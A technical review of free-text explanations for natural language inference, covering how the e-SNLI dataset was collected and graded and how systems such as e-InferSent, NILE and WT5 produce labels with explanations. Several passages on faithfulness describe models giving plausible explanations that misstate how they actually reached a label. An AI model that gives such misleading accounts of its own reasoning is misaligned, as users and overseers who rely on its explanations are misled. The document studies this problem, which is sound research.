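# Free-text explanations for natural language inference: how models are trained to give them and what the evaluation scores measure

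## The task and the e-SNLI dataset

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, or neutral if it does neither. Some papers call the task recognising textual entailment. A free-text explanation justifies the label in ordinary sentences, and its writer may use words that don't appear in the input.

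Models learn to write free-text explanations from human examples. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) supplied written reasons for about 570,000 inference pairs. The explanations that trained models write are harder to judge than their labels, which are either right or wrong. Two good explanations of the same pair can share hardly any words, a fluent explanation can be false, and a true one can have nothing to do with how the model reached its label. Most of the scores in use rely on the e-SNLI explanations or on Camburu and colleagues' notion of a correct one, so it matters how those explanations were collected and how good they are.

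### One pair for each label

In one entailment example, the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck." The annotator explains that leaning over the truck implies touching it. In NLI, entailment means that a reader would ordinarily conclude the hypothesis from the premise, so this explanation is acceptable even though a man could lean over a truck without touching it.

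In the contradiction pair, the premise describes an adult in black who "holds a stick," and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The annotator explains that holding a stick requires hands, so the adult is not empty-handed.

This report often returns to the neutral pair. Its premise is a caption about a child laughing in a yellow plastic swing, with a dark-haired woman in pink and coral pants behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." The caption doesn't rule out a mother and daughter, but the woman could also be an aunt or a babysitter, so the label is neutral.

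### Why highlighted words do not state a reason

A simpler kind of explanation marks the words of the input that matter most. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) call these highlights in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations. Highlights work well enough for a film review, where marking "horrendous" shows why the label is negative.

Inference is different because the label depends on a relation between words. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that picks out "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". A reader who sees those four words cannot tell whether the model learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman. The reader also cannot tell whether it matched "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors", or matched anything at all. In the swing pair, marking "child", "woman", "mother" and "daughter" likewise shows what the reason is about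 but doesn't give the reason, which depends on the phrase "does not imply", found in neither sentence.

Adding the missing relations to the highlighted words improves an explanation but doesn't complete it. In *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, Abzianidze (2023) discusses a premise about drugs that slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease, paired with the hypothesis "Alzheimer's disease is treated using drugs." Highlighting "slow down", "halt" and "treated", and adding that slowing down and halting are both ways of treating, still leaves out most of the argument. It doesn't explain, for example, why the inference holds despite the "or" (either way the drug treats the disease), or why a claim about when the drugs work best implies that they work.

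Neutral pairs are the hardest to explain with highlights. Wiegreffe and Marasović hold that a valid highlight must be sufficient, meaning that the marked words alone reasonably indicate the label. But a pair is neutral because of information missing from the premise, and annotators can't mark words that aren't there. One e-SNLI premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and its hypothesis describes a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. The annotator marked "man" and "running on the sidewalk". Without the premise, those words could fit any of the three labels.

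A large advantage of highlights is that a program can score them by counting overlaps with the words a human marked. Free text, unlike highlights, can state the reason for the swing label. Abzianidze rates free text as the more complete form of explanation, but one that no automatic method scores reliably.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what led the model to its output.

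A classifier might ignore the premise of the swing pair and output neutral because hypotheses that mention family relations were mostly neutral in its training data. A second network, trained on human explanations, could then take the pair and the label and write "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." Readers will find this convincing, and it is a good reason for the label, but it is a false account of the classifier, which never compared "child" with "daughter". A faithful explanation would be something like "hypotheses about mothers are usually neutral", but nobody would accept that as a reason for the label.

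The classifier is invented, but both parts of the example are realistic. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier findings that "friends" and "old" appear very often in neutral hypotheses, and "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly in contradictory ones, so a model could learn such shortcuts. Jacovi and Goldberg use a text generator trained on human explanations as their example of a system with plausibility but no guarantee of faithfulness. They worry most about settings like a court, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey by Luo, Ivison and colleagues, likewise treats a convincing explanation that is neither faithful nor accurate as a possible worst case.

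Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which also covers the making of e-SNLI, adds the criterion of correctness. An explanation is correct if it gives a sound argument for the true label, regardless of what happened inside the model. Correctness is close to plausibility, though people can find a wrong argument convincing. The e-SNLI annotators wrote arguments for labels without seeing any model, so their explanations can serve as a standard of correctness but not of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no human judgement can serve as a standard of faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation.

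In practice, models that give more plausible explanations may also tend to give more faithful ones. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to grade the plausibility of several models' explanations on e-SNLI and a second dataset, and measured faithfulness separately. The two scores correlated positively, and large and instruction-tuned models tended to do better on both. The researchers urge caution because the sample was small. A correlation between models also wouldn't show whether a particular explanation is faithful.

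### Where the pairs come from

e-SNLI adds explanations to the sentence pairs and labels of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built from photo captions and described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The premises are mostly captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, saw a caption but never the photo. Using the caption and their knowledge of the world, they wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, of which 550,152 are for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing.

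The captions solved a problem in earlier datasets, where it was unclear whether two sentences referred to the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues point out that contradictions almost vanish if sentences aren't assumed to share an event, but if they are, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence about the appointment of a Supreme Court justice. In SNLI both sentences describe one photo, so a worker could safely assume the same people and the same moment. The e-SNLI explanations rely on this assumption. For example, holding a stick contradicts being empty-handed only if there is one adult in the scene and both sentences are about that adult.

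Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about 57,000 of the pairs, including all those in the validation and test sets. The final label was the one that at least three of the five people chose. All five agreed on 58.3% of the pairs. On 6.8% the majority chose a different label from the person who wrote the pair, and on 2.0% there was no majority. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, which suggests that people differ about how much a caption leaves open.

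The e-SNLI annotators were given the label along with the pair and had to justify it. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that someone who doubts a label can offer a hypothesis at best and a guess at worst. For the great majority of the training pairs, nobody else checked the label. If the checked pairs are typical, about 9% of the unchecked ones have a label that a majority of five people would not have supported, and each of those pairs has an explanation written to justify that label.

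### Highlight first, then write

Camburu and colleagues also recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk and asked them to explain why the label fits the pair. Annotators were to focus on the less obvious elements, skip whatever the hypothesis repeats from the premise, and write a self-contained explanation. "Anyone can knit, not just women" meets the last requirement, but "It cannot be inferred they are women" does not, because a reader without the pair cannot tell who "they" are. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that requiring self-contained explanations was a design choice and that an explanation can be valid without being self-contained. Being self-contained also makes it easier to guess the label from the explanation alone.

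Each task had two steps. Annotators first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, and then composed an explanation using those words. The highlighting rules differed by label:

- For entailment, annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise. Marking words in the hypothesis was welcome but optional.
- For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence.
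- For neutral, they had to mark at least one word in the hypothesis and could not mark any in the premise.

Camburu explains the neutral rule as a precaution against a mistake annotators were prone to make. They would focus on details in the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, when only details in the hypothesis that are missing from the premise matter. In the swing pair, the pink and coral pants appear only in the premise, so they have no bearing on the label. The pair is neutral because the hypothesis adds information, above all "mother" and "daughter". Contradictions needed no such precaution because they usually hold in both directions. Entailments didn't need one either, since people naturally write that a dog is an animal and hardly ever that an animal is a dog.

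The drawback is that highlights for neutral pairs cover only one of the two sentences. An annotator could mark "mother" and "daughter" but not "woman" and "child", although the explanation needs all four words. Anyone who later uses the highlights to judge which words a model attends to will be missing the relevant words from the other sentence.

Checks in the web browser then blocked submissions that were obviously bad. An explanation needed at least three tokens (roughly, words) and could not be a copy of the premise or the hypothesis. It had to contain at least half of the highlighted words, spelled exactly the same way. The authors did not require all of them because they feared this would force ungrammatical sentences. It also needed some words that the annotator had not highlighted, because an explanation has to connect the key words, not just list them. These checks covered only form,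 so a false explanation such as "Woman implies mother" would have passed them all.

e-SNLI has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. Researchers compare generated explanations with these human-written reference explanations, and having three allows a little for the many ways to word a valid reason. The 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 explanations each, according to the conference version by Camburu and colleagues, which fits the size of the dataset. The preprint mistakenly gives the average as 860, which would mean more than five million explanations, and Wiegreffe and Marasović repeat the error in their review.

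The number of explanations per annotator varied widely, with a standard deviation of 403, nearly five times the average. The two figures imply that a randomly chosen explanation came, on average, from someone who wrote nearly 2,000 of them. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite evidence from other datasets that models can overfit to the traits of individual annotators when a small pool writes most of the data. A model trained on e-SNLI presumably learns some of the writing habits of its few hundred most prolific annotators.

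### What counts as correct

Camburu and colleagues required an explanation for entailment to justify every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise. For neutral and contradiction, one valid reason was enough, though annotators could list everything relevant.

A hypothesis is true only if every part of it is true, so an argument for entailment has to support every part, while a single conflict with the premise is enough for a contradiction. In the swing pair, "woman does not imply mother" would have earned full marks by itself. The annotator gave two reasons and could have given more, since the woman in the premise is standing behind the child rather than playing with her.

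The rule is looser for neutral pairs than it first appears. A neutral label requires that the premise not entail the hypothesis and that the two be compatible. The explanation that a woman need not be a mother shows only the first, and readers infer the second themselves. Abzianidze remarks that neutral relations are hard to explain because they have no proof of the kind that exists for entailment and contradiction.

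To check the quality of the collection, the authors graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation that gave k of the n required arguments scored k/n. In practice, partial scores apply to entailment, as Camburu makes clear in the thesis, because one good argument earns the full point for the other labels. For example, if the premise is "A woman is walking her dog in the park" and the hypothesis is "A person is in the park," a full explanation needs two points, that a woman is a person and that walking in the park means being there. An explanation with only the first point would score 1/2.

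### Templates and error rates

The graders also gave no credit to explanations that were true but uninformative. Some annotators had passed the browser checks by pasting both sentences into a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". For the swing pair, the result is a long sentence that restates the label and doesn't mention how a woman differs from a mother.

Camburu and colleagues listed these frames, 56 by the count of Wiegreffe and Marasović, and used them to filter the whole dataset. For each explanation, they filled in every frame with its premise and hypothesis, then measured the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They sent explanations with a distance below 10 back for re-annotation, which came to 11% of the dataset. This low threshold catches only near-exact copies. An annotator who pasted in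 the swing caption without "in pink and coral pants" would have passed the filter, because that phrase is more than 20 characters long.

The authors report a final error rate of 9.62% overall, with 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction. Because the grading allowed partial credit, these figures are most naturally read as shares of credit lost, so 19.55% does not mean that one in five entailment explanations is entirely wrong.

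The overall rate of 9.62% is hard to reconcile with the rates for the three labels. SNLI has almost equal numbers of each label, and an equal mix of the three rates gives about 12.1%. An overall rate of 9.62% would require fewer than a fifth of the sampled pairs to be entailments, which would be strange for a random sample of 1,000. The authors do not report the number of pairs per label. A rate closer to 12% is probably a better estimate for the whole dataset.

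Camburu and colleagues offer two reasons for the high error rate on entailment pairs. Annotators had an incentive to keep their answers short and often gave one argument where the pair called for several. Also, in many entailment pairs the hypothesis is almost a subset of the premise, and annotators just repeated it as a statement. Camburu concedes in the thesis that this repetition is not strictly an error, since such pairs have nothing of note to explain. It counted as one because the annotator could still have phrased an argument.

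A good part of the gap therefore comes from the grading standard. Entailment is the only label for which an explanation loses marks for leaving something out, and on the easiest entailment pairs a natural answer gets no marks. The figures show that a model trained on e-SNLI will see many incomplete entailment explanations and is likely to produce more of them, but they do not show that people reason worse about entailment.

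### Sentence patterns that remain

Even after the filter, most explanations follow a small number of patterns, and each pattern belongs to one label. Camburu identified 28 patterns by hand: 13 for entailment, 6 for neutral and 9 for contradiction. The table lists some of them beside the frames the filter was meant to remove.

| Label | Frames filtered out | Patterns that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | [premise] implies [hypothesis] | X is a type of Y; if X, then Y; X must be Y |
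| Neutral | Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis] | not all X are Y; X is not necessarily Y; X does not imply Y |
| Contradiction | It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis] | one cannot X and Y at the same time; X is the opposite of Y; X is not Y |

The swing explanation uses the neutral pattern "X does not imply Y" twice. The filtered frames and the remaining patterns in the table often have nearly the same wording, but different text fills their slots. In the filtered frames, an annotator pastes in whole sentences. To use one of the remaining patterns, the annotator has to find the two phrases that determine the label, here "woman" and "mother" out of some thirty words, and that choice is what makes the explanation informative.

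Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that template-like explanations can be informative. If people naturally explain a task in set forms, they argue, dataset builders should accept the structure and document it. This seems right for inference, where there are a limited number of ways to say that one thing follows from another. Camburu describes the patterns as a natural consequence of the task, and no instruction imposed them. When Camburu later matched the output of a model trained on e-SNLI against the list, all but 2.6% of the test pairs had an explanation containing a listed pattern or a negation.

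Because the explanations follow regular patterns, a model can learn the pattern for each label long before it learns to fill it in correctly. For example, "a man is not necessarily a person" has the form of a good explanation for the neutral label, but it is false.

### Datasets that followed

Researchers have since adapted the e-SNLI explanations to other tasks. One dataset, e-δ-NLI, has automatically produced explanations for defeasible inference, where new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that models trained on e-SNLI reproduced its templates on that task. Another dataset, e-SNLI-VE, replaces each premise with the photograph that the caption described. This introduced many errors because the SNLI workers never saw the photographs. A photograph of the swing, for example, might well show that the woman is young and is playing with the child,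 which the caption did not mention. The dataset's creators therefore had to re-annotate the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets.

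## How models are built to output a label and an explanation

A model that justifies its labels has two outputs to produce, and its designers must decide which comes first. Write x for the premise and hypothesis, l for the label and e for the explanation. There are two ways to factor the probability of a label and an explanation together:

p(l, e | x) = p(l | x) × p(e | x, l) = p(e | x) × p(l | x, e)

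The first product corresponds to predict-then-explain, where a model picks the label and then writes an explanation given that label. The second corresponds to explain-then-predict, where the model writes the explanation first and then uses it to pick the label. The two products are mathematically equal, but systems built from them differ because their networks learn from different inputs. Designers can also leave an input out. Camburu and colleagues built one system of each kind for e-SNLI, and in their explain-then-predict system, the network that outputs the label receives the explanation but not the premise or the hypothesis.

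### Predict-then-explain: e-InferSent

The predict-then-explain system, e-InferSent, adds an explanation writer to an existing NLI classifier called InferSent. It has an encoder, a classifier and a decoder.

The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that goes through a sentence word by word, once in each direction. For each position in its output, it keeps the largest value that occurs anywhere in the sentence. The result is one vector of 4,096 numbers per sentence, u for the premise and v for the hypothesis. The encoder handles the two sentences separately, so the comparison between them begins only in the feature vector

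f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v],

which joins the two sentence vectors, the absolute difference at each position and the product at each position. The classifier turns f into probabilities for the three labels. Its three layers have no non-linear functions between them, so they amount to a single linear map. Anything the classifier picks up about how the two sentences interact must therefore come from the differences and products.

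The decoder is another LSTM, which writes the explanation one word at a time from a vocabulary of about 12,000 words. The vector f sets the decoder's initial state and is also an input at every step, along with the previous word. To tie the explanation to the label, Camburu and colleagues put the label in front of the explanation as an ordinary word, such as "neutral". This is the correct label from the dataset during training and the classifier's prediction at test time.

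Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L_total = α L_label + (1 − α) L_explanation

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The label loss covers one choice among three, whereas the explanation loss adds up over every word. For example, a classifier that gives each label a probability of 1/3 has a label loss of ln 3, or about 1.1. If a decoder gave each of the eleven words in the swing explanation ("Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother") a probability of 1/10, its loss would be 11 × ln 10, or about 25. Without a weight to balance the two losses, training would mostly improve the wording of the explanations.

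Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, with four decoder sizes, and kept the combination with the highest label accuracy on the validation set. That combination, α = 0.6 with the smallest decoder, reached 84.37%, against 84.30% for InferSent without explanations. This α corrects little of the imbalance between the two losses. In the example above, the weighted losses are about 0.7 for the label and 10 for the explanation. Camburu and colleagues did not choose the settings for explanation quality because they wanted to know whether a model could give explanations without losing label accuracy. They left other trade-offs to future work.

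Because the decoder receives f, its errors also change the encoder during training, which seems to improve the encoder. Sentence vectors from e-InferSent did significantly better than those from InferSent on four of ten other language tasks and significantly worse on one. With a decoder trained to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead, the vectors did worse on six tasks and better on two, so adding a text generator does not by itself explain the improvement.

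For the swing pair, the encoder compresses the 22-word caption into u and the hypothesis into v. Suppose the classifier gives neutral the highest probability. The decoder starts from f and the word "neutral", and if it works correctly, it writes that a child need not be a daughter. The decoder has no access to the caption, so it cannot recover a detail that f has lost. It also receives no information about how the classifier arrived at neutral. A classifier that relied on a shortcut would pass on the same f and label word as one that compared "woman" with "mother", so the explanation would be the same.

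The label word steers the explanation even when the label is wrong. One test premise describes three young men in hoods facing the camera in the middle of a quiet street, and the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture. The correct label is entailment, but e-InferSent predicted neutral and explained that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean they are posing. This is a fair argument for neutral if one overlooks the camera. The decoder receives only correct labels in training, but about one in six is wrong at test time, so it then has to generate explanations for labels that don't fit the pair.

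### Explain-then-predict

Camburu and colleagues consider it more natural to think of an explanation first and then decide on a label from it. Their second system does this with two separately trained networks. The first, the generator, keeps the encoder and decoder of e-InferSent but has no classifier and no label word, which amounts to setting α to 0. The second takes an explanation and outputs a label.

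This works on e-SNLI because the explanations usually reveal the label. A classifier given only the human-written explanations from the test set predicted 96.83% of the labels correctly. Camburu and colleagues point out that explanations outside e-SNLI need not reveal the label. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

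They built the generator in two versions. The simpler one works from a fixed vector, like e-InferSent. The other uses attention, which lets the decoder consult the individual words of both sentences each time it writes a word. Let h_t be the encoder's vector for word t of the premise and d the current state of the decoder. The attention module computes a relevance score for each word, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum:

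- s_t = ⟨tanh(W_c d + b_c), tanh(W_1 h_t + b_1)⟩
- w_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_k exp(s_k)
- c = Σ_t w_t tanh(W_2 h_t + b_2)

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, and training sets the values of each W and b. A second module with its own parameters does the same for the hypothesis. The decoder then receives both sums and the word it generated last.

On the swing pair, a generator with attention could put most of its weight on "child" in the premise and "daughter" in the hypothesis while it writes the first half of the explanation, and on "woman" and "mother" while it writes the second. The classifier then receives only the finished explanation. It can output neutral from the phrase "does not imply" alone, and would presumably do the same for "Dog does not imply cat".

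The explain-then-predict models were about two points less accurate on labels than e-InferSent, but a much larger share of their explanations were correct, especially with attention. Besides changing the order of label and explanation, Camburu and colleagues trained the generator only to predict the human-written explanations and chose the decoder size by how well it did so. This difference in training and model selection could alone account for much of the improvement in explanations.

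They conclude that when this system predicts a correct label, there is more reason to trust that it did so for the right reasons. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) disagree in *NILE*. They argue that the generator must infer the correct label before it can explain it. Each label's explanations have their own typical sentence patterns, so the second network only needs to recognise the pattern. The generator would then be making the decision, and the explanation would justify it after the fact, much as in e-InferSent.

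### NILE: an explanation for every label

Kumar and Talukdar generate an explanation for each of the three labels and use a second network to choose among them. To generate the explanations, they fine-tune three copies of GPT-2 medium, a pretrained language model with about 345 million parameters. One copy is trained on the entailment pairs of e-SNLI, one on the contradiction pairs and one on the neutral pairs. Each copy's input is the premise and hypothesis, followed by a marker that opens the explanation, and the training loss is computed only on the explanation. At test time, every copy explains the pair as if its own label were correct.

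For the swing pair, the three generators might write:

- **Entailment:** "A mother is a woman and a daughter is a child."
- **Contradiction:** "The woman cannot be standing behind the child and playing with her at the same time."
- **Neutral:** "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

These candidates are invented, but NILE generated a similar set for a premise about two women embracing and a hypothesis about sisters hugging goodbye. Its entailment generator produced "Sisters are women." Like the entailment candidate for the swing pair, this is true but gives the implication in the wrong direction, since the hypothesis would follow only if women were sisters.

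The second network, which Kumar and Talukdar call the explanation processor, turns the candidates into a score for each label, and the highest score wins. It is a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model often used for classification. They tried three ways of computing the scores:

- *Independent* scores each explanation separately, so the score for entailment depends only on the entailment explanation.
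- *Aggregate* computes one score for an explanation's evidence in favour of its label and another for the evidence against it. A bad entailment explanation such as "A dog is a cat" then counts towards contradiction, and the other way round. Neutral gets only the score in its favour, because a bad neutral explanation doesn't reveal which of the other labels is right.
- *Append* joins the three explanations into one text and computes all three scores from it.

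In a version called NILE-PH, the processor receives only the explanations. Kumar and Talukdar expected the Independent score to represent how true an explanation is, but a true explanation, such as "Sisters are women", may not support the label for a particular pair. The processor can hardly assess that support without the premise and hypothesis, so the full version of NILE provides them too. Label accuracy on the test set rose from 84.1% to 90.7% for the Independent processor.

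Some of that gain could come from a processor that predicts the label from the sentences without using the explanations. Kumar and Talukdar left Append out of the full version for this reason. The Independent processor has to make some use of the explanations, because without them its inputs for the three labels would be identical and so would its scores. But it could use a candidate's wording only to recognise it as an entailment explanation, and then judge from the sentences alone whether the pair is an entailment.

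To close the loophole, Kumar and Talukdar added negative examples to the training data. For an entailment pair, the processor must score the right explanation above two randomly drawn entailment explanations. All three have wording typical of entailment, so the processor has to use their content to tell them apart. Adding the negative examples made little difference to label accuracy, but when they later swapped explanations between test pairs, only the processors trained with negative examples lost most of their accuracy. Kumar and Talukdar concede that a processor could still learn other shortcuts.

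The full NILE system's accuracy is less than a point below the 91.5% reached by a RoBERTa classifier that takes only the sentences as input. Its larger drawback is computation, since it has well over a billion parameters and runs three generators for every pair. It also suits only tasks with a few fixed labels.

### WT5: label and explanation as one text

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, used a single model instead of separate components. They started from T5, a pretrained Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another, so it classifies by writing the name of the label. To get an explanation too, they put the word "explain" in front of the input and added the explanation to the target text. For the swing pair, the input begins with "explain nli", followed by the two sentences, and the target is "neutral explanation: Child does not imply daughter and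 woman does not imply mother." Without "explain", the target is just "neutral". A single model that writes both the label and the explanation is called a self-rationalizing model.

T5 and its training procedure need no changes. There is also no α to set, and the label is the first word or so of a text whose words all count in the loss. As with e-InferSent, however, Narang and colleagues chose which version to keep by its label accuracy on the validation set.

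The prefix lets a single training set mix examples that have explanations with examples that have only labels. Narang and colleagues used this to test how many explanations the model needs, keeping all the e-SNLI labels but reducing the explanations to as few as 100. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, kept roughly the same label accuracy. Its explanations became less similar to the human-written ones as it was given fewer to train on, but with 100 they still scored higher on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, than the best system of 2018. The pretrained model could already write fluent English, and e-SNLI explanations follow a few patterns for each label, so 100 examples may be enough to learn the style. BLEU doesn't measure whether the arguments are equally sound.

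The same method can produce explanations for other datasets. Narang and colleagues trained the model on e-SNLI with explanations and on MNLI, an inference dataset with more varied texts, without them. When they put "explain" in front of MNLI pairs, the model explained those too. Getting it to explain answers to commonsense questions was harder. They had to relabel the questions as premises and add a list of answer choices to the inference pairs, and even then the model did not always produce an explanation.

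The paper acknowledges that the explanation may not be the real reason for the label, because the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

### What the label and the explanation can depend on

| Design | Inputs to the label | Inputs to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| e-InferSent | Feature vector f | Feature vector f and the label word |
| Explain-then-predict (2018) | The explanation alone | The pair |
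| NILE | All three explanations, plus the pair in the full version | The pair and an assumed label |
| WT5 | The pair | The pair and the label already written |

e-InferSent and WT5 produce the label first, so changing the explanation cannot change the label, as it can in the other two designs. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from Siegel's earlier work between two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the prediction depends on it, which is possible only if it comes before the answer. It is explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes how the model decided, which an explanation written afterwards can also do. Putting the explanation first therefore makes causal faithfulness possible but does not guarantee explanatory faithfulness. For example, the 2018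 classifier depends entirely on the explanation, but it may use only the words "does not imply".

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested whether a model that writes explanations without being given labels can still infer them. They trained one T5 model to write an explanation from the premise and hypothesis alone, and another to write the label and then the explanation. They trained a third model on human-written explanations to predict the label from the explanation. It predicted the correct label for 97.67% of the human-written explanations, 90.52% of those from the model that wrote the label first, and 89.11% of those from the model without labels.

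These results support Kumar and Talukdar's premise, since a generator could not write explanations that point to the correct label nine times out of ten without inferring something about the label. They also suggest that leaving the label out lowers scores only slightly on e-SNLI, which has three labels and over half a million training examples. The gap was much larger on a set of commonsense questions, where each question has its own answer choices and there are only a few thousand examples. The score there was 62.00% with the label first and 53.47% without it.

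The claim that the generator must infer the label *first* is harder to establish. A generator writes one word at a time, and "Child" could begin an explanation for any of the three labels. The label becomes clear only around "does not imply", so the generator might not infer it until then. This weakens the objection only slightly, because the classifier could still rely on the pattern alone. The e-SNLI annotators also knew the label before they wrote, so a generator trained to imitate them learns to justify a conclusion rather than reach one. The objection applies less to a text that works through intermediate steps before the label is decided.

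Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that an explanation alone may not contain enough information for a classifier to determine the answer. On two versions of the commonsense dataset, giving the classifier the question as well as a human-written explanation raised its accuracy by 6 to 12 points. On e-SNLI, adding the sentence pair raised accuracy by only about one point. They attribute this small gain to the instruction to write self-contained explanations, so the 2018 design suits e-SNLI partly because of how Camburu and colleagues collected the data.

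### Training on a few dozen explanations

WT5 needed few explanations but still used all the labels. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number of both. Its benchmark, FEB, covers e-SNLI and three other datasets and allows 48 training examples for each, or 16 per label for e-SNLI. Results from so few examples depend heavily on which ones are chosen, so the benchmark averages over 60 random splits.

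With so little data, the input format matters a great deal. The researchers reasoned that fine-tuning works best if the new examples look like those from pretraining. For e-SNLI, the format that T5 had already seen for natural language inference gave 79.2% label accuracy with the base model, and an infilling format, in which the model fills in the blanks around the word "because", gave 75.1%. A third format posed the task as a question to a related model, and adding "premise:" and "hypothesis:" before the two sentences raised its accuracy from 40.7% to 75.0%.

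Labels were much easier to learn than explanations. The table shows the e-SNLI results for three sizes of T5 and for GPT-3, which was prompted with 28 to 45 examples and not fine-tuned. Plausibility is crowdworkers' average rating, from 0 to 100, of how well an explanation justifies a correctly predicted label.

| Source of explanations | Parameters | Label accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
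| T5 Base | 200 million | 79.2% | 16.7 |
| T5 Large | 770 million | 84.8% | 32.7 |
| T5 3B | 2.8 billion | 87.4% | 41.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 65.4% | 42.4 |
| Human annotators | – | – | 77.4 |

The largest T5 model labelled pairs more accurately than e-InferSent, which was trained on the whole training set. However, T5's pretraining included MNLI, so it had been trained on far more than 48 labelled pairs. GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because Marasović and colleagues did not search for a better prompt, as testing one cost $1,050. Its explanations were still as plausible as those of the best T5 model despite its much lower label accuracy, which suggests that a model can be worse at labelling without being worse at explaining. Entailment was the hardest label to explain for every model, as it was for the e-SNLI annotators, and no model scored above 27.3 on it.

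More training data does not always give better explanations. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on between 1 and 128 examples per label, or on a full dataset, and tested them on 19 datasets not used for training. The base models were T5-Large and OLMo-7B, an open model that, unlike T5, had not already been trained on curated inference data. They trained OLMo to output the label and explanation as two fields in a structured format. T5 nearly reached its final label performance after a handful of examples, while OLMo started low and kept improving.

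Crowdworkers then rated explanations from 13 of the models on a scale from 0 to 1. T5 scored 0.68 whether it was trained on 64 well-chosen e-SNLI examples per label or on the full dataset. OLMo scored 0.64 with 128 examples per label but only 0.41 with all of e-SNLI, the lowest rating of any model. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on one narrow dataset made OLMo forget some of its general abilities. A model fully adapted to photo captions may do poorly on a news article or a scientific claim.

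### Prompting large language models

Large language models can explain a label without training on e-SNLI, and researchers now often use the prompt to set whether the label or the explanation comes first. Siegel and colleagues had 75 models from 13 families explain their answers on e-SNLI and other datasets, sometimes before the label and sometimes after it. Models tended to give their predicted label a higher probability when the explanation came first, as one would expect if the explanation already determines the label.

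WT5's format is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has a T5 model write the label, followed by a sentence such as "The woman cannot be giving a sign and asleep at the same time." In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), the model gives a label, an explanation of one to three sentences and up to three phrases copied exactly from the input, so the output combines free text with highlights. The study also compares asking for the phrases before the explanation with asking for them after. *GIER* (2025) replaces the label with a score from 0 to 10, where the lowest scores mean entailment and the highest mean contradiction, and asks for a reason for the score.

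A prompted model has not learned how SNLI's workers used the labels. In a preliminary test for *GIER*, GPT-4.1 gave the dataset's label for 827 of 1,000 pairs. This is slightly less accurate than e-InferSent, a far weaker model trained on half a million SNLI pairs. Some of the disagreements probably come from labeling conventions, such as whether to assume that both sentences describe the same scene.

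Language models can also write explanations for other models to use, which resembles the explain-then-predict design. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) reports that explanations from GPT-4o raised accuracy on e-SNLI by 17 to 19 points over no explanation. Human-written explanations raised it by 10 to 12 points more than GPT-4o's, but that comparison is hard to interpret because the wording of the human explanations tends to reveal the correct label.

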